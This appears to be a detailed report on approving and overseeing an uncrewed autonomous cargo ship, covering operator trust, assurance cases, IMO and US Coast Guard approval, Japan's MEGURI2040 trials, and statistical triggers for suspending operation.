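The company can recreate this in a simulator by letting the example ship's displayed position drift while every indicator stays green. The depth under the keel and the radar picture of the coast would still be correct, so an operator who checks them should notice the drift. If four of the six operators miss it, the company has found the same weakness before it can cause an accident.

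Experience can build this kind of trust even when the equipment's limits are well known. Aalberg's team spent nine days on Norwegian car ferries with automatic crossing and docking systems. The crossing system gave no collision warnings, so it required the crew's full attention, but seafarers sometimes relied on it too much. In fog, some also deliberately ignored its alarm near the dock so that its emergency stop would hold the ferry in place while they looked around. Procedures required them to take over at any alarm. Aalberg leaves open whether this was clever seamanship or a drift into unsafe habits. Either way, a company that tests only the prescribed uses of a system will miss practices like this.

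Clear cases of too little trust are harder to find, because records may show that a system was off but not why. Aalberg's example is the NCL Salten, which ran aground near Trondheim in May 2025. Police believe that its bridge watch alarm, which checks whether the officer is still responding, was not active. Aalberg notes that nobody knows why. The officer may have distrusted the alarm, found it annoying or forgotten it.

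The reason is better documented for the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Its chief electronics technician told a federal inquiry that the general alarm did not sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the setting was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice.

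People who ignore an alarm may be trusting it as much as it deserves. Only about one in 20 alerts from the example ship's monitor is genuine, so training its operators to trust the alerts would be a mistake. The company has to reduce the number of false alerts first.

### When explanations help

Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe actions by remote operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Porathe has sketched a display to help an operator understand such a situation quickly. It would open when the software raises an alarm, and show the traffic, the software's plan and other possible manoeuvres. A timer would count down until the software acts on its own. The ship would always be following a plan, which the operator could overrule.

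This removes much of the time pressure when the software's plan is good. It does not help if the software fails to detect a problem, because the display would never open. Porathe acknowledges that if the software gets the problem wrong, the display will show the wrong information and waste the operator's time. He had not tested the idea with users.

He also suggests running a copy of the ship's software ashore, so that the screen can show a predicted picture when the link drops out briefly. That could keep the operator informed, but the picture would be an estimate, like the positions on the Royal Majesty's display, and the screen would have to make this obvious.

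Experiments on explanations have had mixed results. In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues had people direct a group of uncrewed vehicles while software recommended plans, three in eight of which were wrong. When the software displayed its reasoning and predictions, participants made better decisions and trusted it more, without a heavier workload. But in a 2021 study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who estimated flat prices with the help of a model were worse at correcting its large mistakes when they could see how it worked, perhaps because there was too much to look at. Gagan Bansal and colleagues also found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a computer's advice whether it was right or wrong.

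None of these experiments took place at sea, but one difference between them may matter to ship designers. Mercado's participants had information that the software lacked, so they could see from its reasoning what it had left out. A remote operator could likewise spot an omission if the display lists three boats that the software is avoiding and the camera shows four. An explanation such as "turning to starboard to give way" is much harder to check, and may make the software sound competent when it isn't.

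The company can test a display that explains the software's manoeuvres by comparing operators' decisions with and without it. Suppose that without explanations, operators accept 90% of the software's good manoeuvres and 40% of its bad ones, and that with explanations, they accept 97% and 55%. In a test with equal numbers of good and bad manoeuvres, their share of correct decisions would fall from 75% to 71%. A questionnaire would probably still show that trust had risen, and the supplier could call the display a success on that basis.

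Schmitz and Braun (2025), in *Trust your MUM*, interviewed 21 potential operators of an autonomous underwater vehicle. The interviewees were more willing to hand over control if they kept a feeling of control, even if they could not actually intervene. The sample was small and chosen for variety, but the finding suggests that an override button can reassure operators even if it does nothing. A company should therefore be wary of counting the button as a safeguard until its operators have used it successfully in tests.

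### Practising failures

Skills fade when people do not use them. Porathe illustrates this with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the automation suddenly handed control to pilots who could not make sense of their instruments. Critics later blamed a loss of basic flying skills. A seafarer on one of the automated ferries similarly worried that crews who had never docked by hand might one day have to take over the docking.

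The example ship would give its operators little practice at manual steering. If it needs manual steering once in 200 passages, or about three times a year, each of its six operators would do it about once every two years. A simulator can give them the same experience every month.

Practice with failures also seems to make people check automated systems more. In a 2008 experiment by J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with help from fault-diagnosis software. Participants who had seen the software make mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. But the training was not enough to stop people from following a wrong diagnosis, so a company cannot assume that an operator who checks more will also make better decisions.

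Too many simulated failures could have the opposite effect. An operator who sees the software fail in every third exercise may start to intervene like operator B. Trainers should therefore tell operators how often each failure is likely to occur at sea, and include long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. After a few months, they should test the operators again with failures left out of the training, because people who have practised a frozen wind reading ten times may have learned to recognise only that failure.

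## Deciding to accept the ship and when to withdraw acceptance

The company now has failure rates for its machinery, detection rates for kayaks, results from thousands of simulated encounters, takeover times for its remote operators and a list of the ethical choices in the design. It has to decide whether to accept the ship based on all this evidence, which can't be added up because it has no common unit.

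An average score can hide a serious weakness in one area. Suppose the company marks the example ship out of 100 and gives it 95 for reliability, 90 for competence and 20 for normative grounding. The average is 68, so the ship passes if the pass mark is 65. But the 20 may mean that nobody can defend the way the ship treats kayakers, and high scores for reliability and competence do not make up for that.

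### An assurance case for the example ship

The people who write an assurance case start with one main claim and break it down into smaller ones. For each, they give the evidence and explain why it supports the claim. They also list any counter-evidence, such as a failed test, that suggests the claim is false.

For the example ship, the main claim might be that the ship is acceptable for carrying containers between the two ports, within its operational envelope, with nobody on board. The smaller claims might look like this (all the entries are assumptions):

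| Claim | Evidence | Counter-evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship keeps working, or fails safely | 300,000 hours on similar ships, one failure-free year, 60 injected faults | The similar ships have engineers on board | Holds |
| It detects and avoids other vessels | Detection trials, simulations, staged encounters | It detected only 88 of 100 yachts on the route | Holds if the ship slows down on summer weekends |
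| Remote operators can take over in time | 58 successes in 60 tests | Both failures came late in a night watch | Holds with shorter night watches |
| The company can justify the ship's priorities | The supplier's statement that the ship obeys COLREG | The planner seems to count a collision as a loss of 3 million euros, and the supplier will not say who chose that figure or let the company change it | Fails |

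The main claim holds only if all four smaller claims do. A second failure-free year would strengthen the first claim but not the fourth. If anything, a ship that never breaks down applies the unexplained figure on more passages.

The company could insist on setting the figure itself, or take the decision away from the planner by fixing a low speed wherever small boats cross the route. It would have to justify that speed too, but it would know who chose it and why. The company should reject the ship if the supplier won't allow either option.

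One objection is that this lets any doubt rule out a ship, and every ship raises some doubts. In practice, the company can often make a claim defensible by narrowing it, as with the yachts and the night watches. The company then loses some sailings but can still use the ship.

Doubts also add up across claims. If the company is 95% confident in each of the first three claims, its confidence that all three are true is between 85% and 95%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. To be sure of having at least 95% confidence in all three together, it would need about 98.3% in each. No such percentage exists for the fourth claim, which depends on whether the reasons are good.

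### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

The people who write the case usually want the ship to enter service, and they are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and explain away the rest. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years.

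Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She would rather have them look for ways it is unsafe. A company can do both by having a second team argue that the ship is not acceptable. The team needs the raw test data, enough time, and a fee that does not depend on the result. Its members should not report to whoever promised customers a start date.

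Two such teams working separately can estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Suppose one finds 20 flaws in the case and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, since both teams are likely to miss the same well-hidden flaws.

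### The five approval steps

The company's own decision does not replace approval by the Administration. IMO sets out five steps, which may overlap:

1. **Preliminary design development.** The applicant submits the concept of operations, early design documents, a high-level risk assessment and a draft "approval basis", which sets out what the ship will have to satisfy.
2. **Preliminary design approval.** The applicant adds the full risk assessment, the task allocation summary, a list of departures from existing rules, and the verification and validation plan.
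3. **Testing.** The applicant carries out the plan, reports the results and updates the design documents.
4. **Final approval.** The applicant submits the final documents, explains why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one, and proposes what later surveys should inspect.
5. **Operation.** The applicant submits new versions of the documents when the approved concept, assumptions or conditions change.

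IMO expects the approval basis to change significantly during the approval process. Changes are reasonable for a new kind of ship, but they also allow an applicant to relax a requirement after failing a test. The company should keep every version of the approval basis, with the date and reason for each change, and give them all to the team arguing against the ship.

Besides the tests with faults and wrong inputs, the verification and validation plan should cover the high-risk functions, the limits within which each system has to work, the cybersecurity features that protect critical parts, and the fallback states. It should also include a timetable with intermediate reports. IMO suggests regular progress reviews by the Administration and by any outside body that checks the results. IMO's list does not cover the ship's priorities or set a number of trials, so the company can add the paired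 tests and its own sample sizes, preferably before the Administration approves the plan.

### What a certificate establishes

The Administration may issue a provisional certificate before the full-scale test, once the applicant has tested the individual systems and the Administration has accepted any simulation results. IMO wants extra protection during this period, such as a mode of operation different from the final one. On the example ship, that could mean having a crew on board.

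For the full certificate, surveyors inspect and test the ship's autonomous and remote functions and its connection to the remote operations centre. The Administration then certifies that these functions "have been demonstrated to be safe" and that the ship complied with the relevant provisions of the Code. The centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

The certificate is worth having because surveyors with no stake in the ship's timetable have seen the ship work, but it gives no failure rate, detection rate or takeover time. Its form has boxes for nine chapters, on subjects such as navigation, connectivity and rescue, but none for the software principles, which fall under the general statement of compliance. The Administration could issue it without anyone having asked how heavily the planner penalises a collision. The company still has to decide whether the ship suits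 its cargo, its customers and the people along its route.

A certificate lapses if the surveys are late, if nobody endorses it on time, or if the ship changes flag. IMO's list of reasons for lapsing does not include a run of near misses. Surveyors look at operating records during annual surveys, but a ship could get steadily worse for months between them.

### How much of the supplier's evidence the company can see

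IMO strongly recommends transparency towards the Administration and any outside verifier during testing, but does not say the same about the company buying the ship. If the shipyard is the applicant, the company may receive little more than the certificate and the attached record. If the company applies, it has to submit the documents and can at least read them, though a supplier may still provide a summary instead of the test data.

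The contract should give the company the results of failed tests as well as passed ones, the software version used in each test, the supplier's list of known faults, and the right to repeat a sample of tests. If the company reruns 300 of the supplier's simulations, chosen at random, and every result matches, it can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the supplier's simulation results would fail to match, but it still will not know whether the supplier chose the right simulations.

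If the supplier withholds information, the assurance case should record the gap as counter-evidence, because a blank in the evidence column is easy to overlook.

### The US Coast Guard's approach

American guidance relies more on local officers. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026), a work instruction dated 1 June, sets out how Coast Guard officers should assess such vessels. It does not bind companies or implement the MASS Code.

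Many of these vessels are survey craft and similar boats that the Coast Guard does not inspect, and no specific rules on autonomy exist for them. The captain of the port, the officer responsible for a port area, weighs the risks and may restrict or stop operations. Companies would be wise to give notice and have a concept of operations ready that includes, among other things, an emergency contact, procedures for lost communications, and evidence of the remote operators' training. It should also explain how vessel and operator will comply with COLREG, whereas IMO has a sequence of tests for this.

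Ships that do need inspection face stricter limits. The local inspection officer sends the proposal to headquarters for a recommendation before deciding and cannot set the number of licensed officers below the legal minimum. A US-flagged version of the example ship would therefore probably need officers on board. The Coast Guard may allow autonomous systems under human supervision on a trial basis and encourages owners to record hours of use, alarms and maintenance during the trial.

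A captain of the port can react to a local danger, such as a regatta, that a distant flag state never considered. But a company whose ship visits three port areas may get three different decisions. The company can appeal an order, which stays in force during the appeal.

### Introducing the ship in stages

A company does not have to go straight from a full crew to none. For the example ship, the stages might be:

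1. The crew steers, and the software only proposes manoeuvres.
2. The software steers, with an officer on the bridge.
3. The bridge is empty, a remote operator supervises, and a crew remains on board.
4. Nobody is on board, but the ship sails only in daylight and good visibility, with a tug on call.
5. The ship uses its whole operational envelope.

If the company completes 150 passages at one stage without a problem that needed someone on board, it can say with 95% confidence that such problems arise on no more than 2% of passages, or up to about 12 times a year. With 300 passages, which take 25 weeks, the limit falls to about six a year. Staging is a good way to find common problems, but it cannot rule out rare ones.

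A crew can also hide problems by solving them, so the company should keep a log like the one from the crewed ship's engineers. The log should also record what the officers do, such as slowing down a little early, and whether the remote operator had noticed the same problem.

Command from shore remains untested until the crew leaves at the start of stage four, because IMO wants the master on board whenever anyone else is. The future master can practise at the centre during stage three, while the master on board remains responsible.

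### What happened on the Japanese ships

The ferry Olympia Dream Seto carries up to 500 passengers between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima. It is one of the four ships in the second stage of Japan's MEGURI2040 project. NYK, a shipping group that takes part in the project, reports in *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026) that the ferry reached commercial service in two steps. After a first inspection in July 2025, it was an "initial-stage" autonomous ship, with people involved in every task of the navigation system. After a second inspection in December, it could sail with its ordinary crew and without the developers.

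Japan inspected the ferry, and later three cargo ships, under national rules. The new container ship Genbu passed its government inspection on 28 January 2026, two days after the classification society ClassNK certified it. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026), an announcement by the project's main funder, calls such classification a de facto requirement for insurance and finance. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) reports that all four ships had passed inspection by 25 March.

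None of this was approval to sail without a crew. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) noted in its announcement of the ferry's certificate, *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025), that crew are always on board for now, answering the radio and watching for other ships' lights and the signal shapes they hoist by day. In an earlier comparison of the four ships, *実証運航船４隻の比較*, MLIT also left the ferry's visual lookout to people. The other three ships had cameras for this, but people on all four still had to recognise sound signals and distress calls.

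Publicity for the project gives a different impression. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes the cargo ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 as starting "fully crewless operations". But the project's director told NYK that the idea is to leave the bridge unmanned and keep people on board who can step in when traffic is heavy or the system becomes less stable. A company that cites these ships as a precedent should also cite the ministry's conditions.

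Operators can learn less from performance figures than the certificates might suggest. *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that the system on the Hokuren Maru No. 2 achieved an average operational rate of 96% in its first tests, in 2023. If that is the share of time the system was working, people had to take over for nearly an hour a day. The figure does not show why they took over, or whether they did so in time.

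The project has also tested smaller crews before trying to introduce them. *Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a drill on the Genbu with six people instead of the usual eight or nine. This is sound reasoning, because a navigation system that does an officer's work on the bridge cannot replace that officer in fighting a fire. The ministry has also studied how the ships change their crews' workload, and scheduled an interim report for 5 August 2026 (MLIT, *第６回「自動運航船検討会」を開催します*, 2026).

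### Watching the ship in service

Accidents are too rare to show whether a ship is getting worse, so the company has to watch for more common events. Suppose the example ship comes within 300 metres of a small boat on one passage in 20, or about 31 times a year. If that number doubles, the company will notice within months.

The company can count close passes automatically from the logged tracks and compare the total with the number the remote operators report. If the tracks show 30 and the operators reported 12, the operators either did not see the other 18 or did not consider them dangerous. Other useful counts are late detections, false alarms, link outages and departures from the operational envelope. Boats the ship never detected will be missing from its tracks, so the company also needs a telephone number that kayakers can call.

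The company can use the same logs to check whether the ship still follows its stated priorities. Every few months, it can compare how much room the ship gave to small boats and large ships in similar encounters. The company can also check that it has kept its own promises, such as paying for a safety boat in summer.

The number of interventions is hard to interpret because it depends on the operators as well as the ship. A rise may be due to worse software or a nervous new operator. Someone should replay each intervention in the simulator to see what would have happened without it.

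### Working out a trigger

The company can set a trigger before the results worsen. If it waits until then to decide what counts as bad, it will be tempted to delay further. Suppose that at acceptance one passage in 50 needed an intervention. The example ship makes 48 passages in four weeks, so about one should need an intervention in that time, but chance alone will sometimes produce more.

If passages are independent, the probability of exactly k passages with an intervention is:

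C(48, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages out of 48. The formula gives a probability of 37.9% for none, 37.1% for one, 17.8% for two, 5.6% for three and 1.3% for four. These add up to 99.7%, so five or more would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

| Trigger in 48 passages | Chance of a false alarm at the old rate of 1 in 50 | Chance of noticing a rise to 1 in 10 |
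|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7.1% | 87% |
| 4 or more | 1.5% | 72% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 53% |

With a trigger of three, the company would investigate a false alarm nearly once a year, compared with about once in 28 years with a trigger of five. If the trigger of five goes off, something has therefore almost certainly changed. A company might check the logs at three and stop uncrewed passages at five. If it reviews the last 48 passages after every trip instead of every four weeks, it will notice problems sooner but have a false alarm at five roughly once in eight years.

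A trigger of five detects slow decline poorly. If the rate doubles to one in 25, the company will wait nearly two years on average before a four-week period reaches five. The company can add a yearly limit of 22. The yearly count would reach that limit by chance in just under 1% of years at the old rate, but in about three years out of four at the doubled rate.

The old rate may be wrong. If the company estimated it from three interventions in 150 passages, the true rate could be anything from 0.4% to 5.7%. At 5.7%, five or more interventions would occur in about one in seven four-week periods, even if the ship had not changed. The company should still stop and investigate, because it accepted the ship based on a rate that was too low. Bad weather also makes interventions cluster, which produces more false alarms than the formula predicts.

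A long run without interventions also deserves attention. At the old rate, the chance of having none in 200 passages is under 2%. Such a run could mean that the software has improved or that the operators have stopped watching closely.

The company should stop uncrewed passages the first time the ship fails to enter a fallback state, the settings file differs from the approved one, or the company discovers that a supplier concealed a failed test.

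### Which changes reopen which checks

IMO recommends an additional survey after major modifications. These may include software updates that could affect compatibility, security or stability, changes to the concept of operations, repairs after serious failures, and any change to the list of remote operations centres. The applicant also has to repeat the part of the risk assessment that the change affects, and the Administration may decide how much work that involves. For the example ship, the company could draw up its own list:

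| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the collision-avoidance software | Standard encounters, search for failures, paired tests, takeover tests if the display changes |
| New cameras or retrained detection software | Detection trials for each type of vessel, tests of the monitor |
| New port or route | Operational envelope, hazard analysis, detection and link tests on the route, consultation with local people |
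| A second ship for the same remote operator | Time budget, tests with simultaneous calls |
| New remote operators or longer watches | Takeover tests for each person, including late at night |
| New price for delay or for a collision | Reasons and consultation, paired tests |
| New marina or mobile-phone mast near the route | Traffic limits, link tests |

Nobody at the company decides on the last change, so somebody has to look out for such things.

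Suppliers may describe every update as minor, but after 12 minor updates in a year, the software may be quite different from the version the company tested. A sensible rule is to repeat the full set of tests after a fixed number of updates, however small each was.

Delaying an urgent security update for tests may be more dangerous than installing it. The company can install it, run the standard encounters overnight, and return the ship to an earlier stage with a crew on board until the other tests are complete.

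### Who may suspend operation

The master can refuse to sail or order the ship into a fallback state, and a remote operator should be able to order the fallback state without asking permission. Above them, the company should name one person who can suspend all uncrewed passages and who has no responsibility for deliveries. A natural choice would be the designated person ashore, whom shipping companies already have under the International Safety Management Code and who has direct access to top management.

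Outside the company, the Administration can withdraw a certificate. If it withdraws the remote operations centre's certificate, it should also review the effect on the ship's own certificate. Port authorities may keep a ship out of their waters. An insurer or classification society can also make operation impractical by ending its cover or certification.

The people doing the work also need a way to ask for a suspension. MLIT's *第５回自動運航船検討会（議事概要）* (2025) summarises a June 2025 meeting of the Japanese ministry's expert panel, where one suggestion was to interrupt the trials or add staff if overwork or safety problems arose. Officials replied that they would monitor the situation and take measures as necessary. Overwork is a good reason for a suspension because it can weaken supervision before any machine fails.

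Any of the people above can stop the ship on suspicion alone, but before restarting it, the company should find the cause, repeat the affected checks and have the independent team review the result. If the company cannot find the cause, or the investigation shows that one of the four claims in the assurance case was false, it should withdraw its acceptance rather than continue the suspension, and treat any later proposal to sail uncrewed as a new application.

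Managers will find it easier to withdraw acceptance if they can keep the ship sailing with a temporary crew. Suppose a cancelled passage costs 10,000 euros and a temporary crew costs 3,000 euros a passage. If the ship makes 48 passages in four weeks, cancelling them all would cost 480,000 euros, but sailing them with a crew would cost 144,000. A crew can take over only if the ship still has a usable bridge and cabins and the company has kept in touch with seafarers who know the ship.
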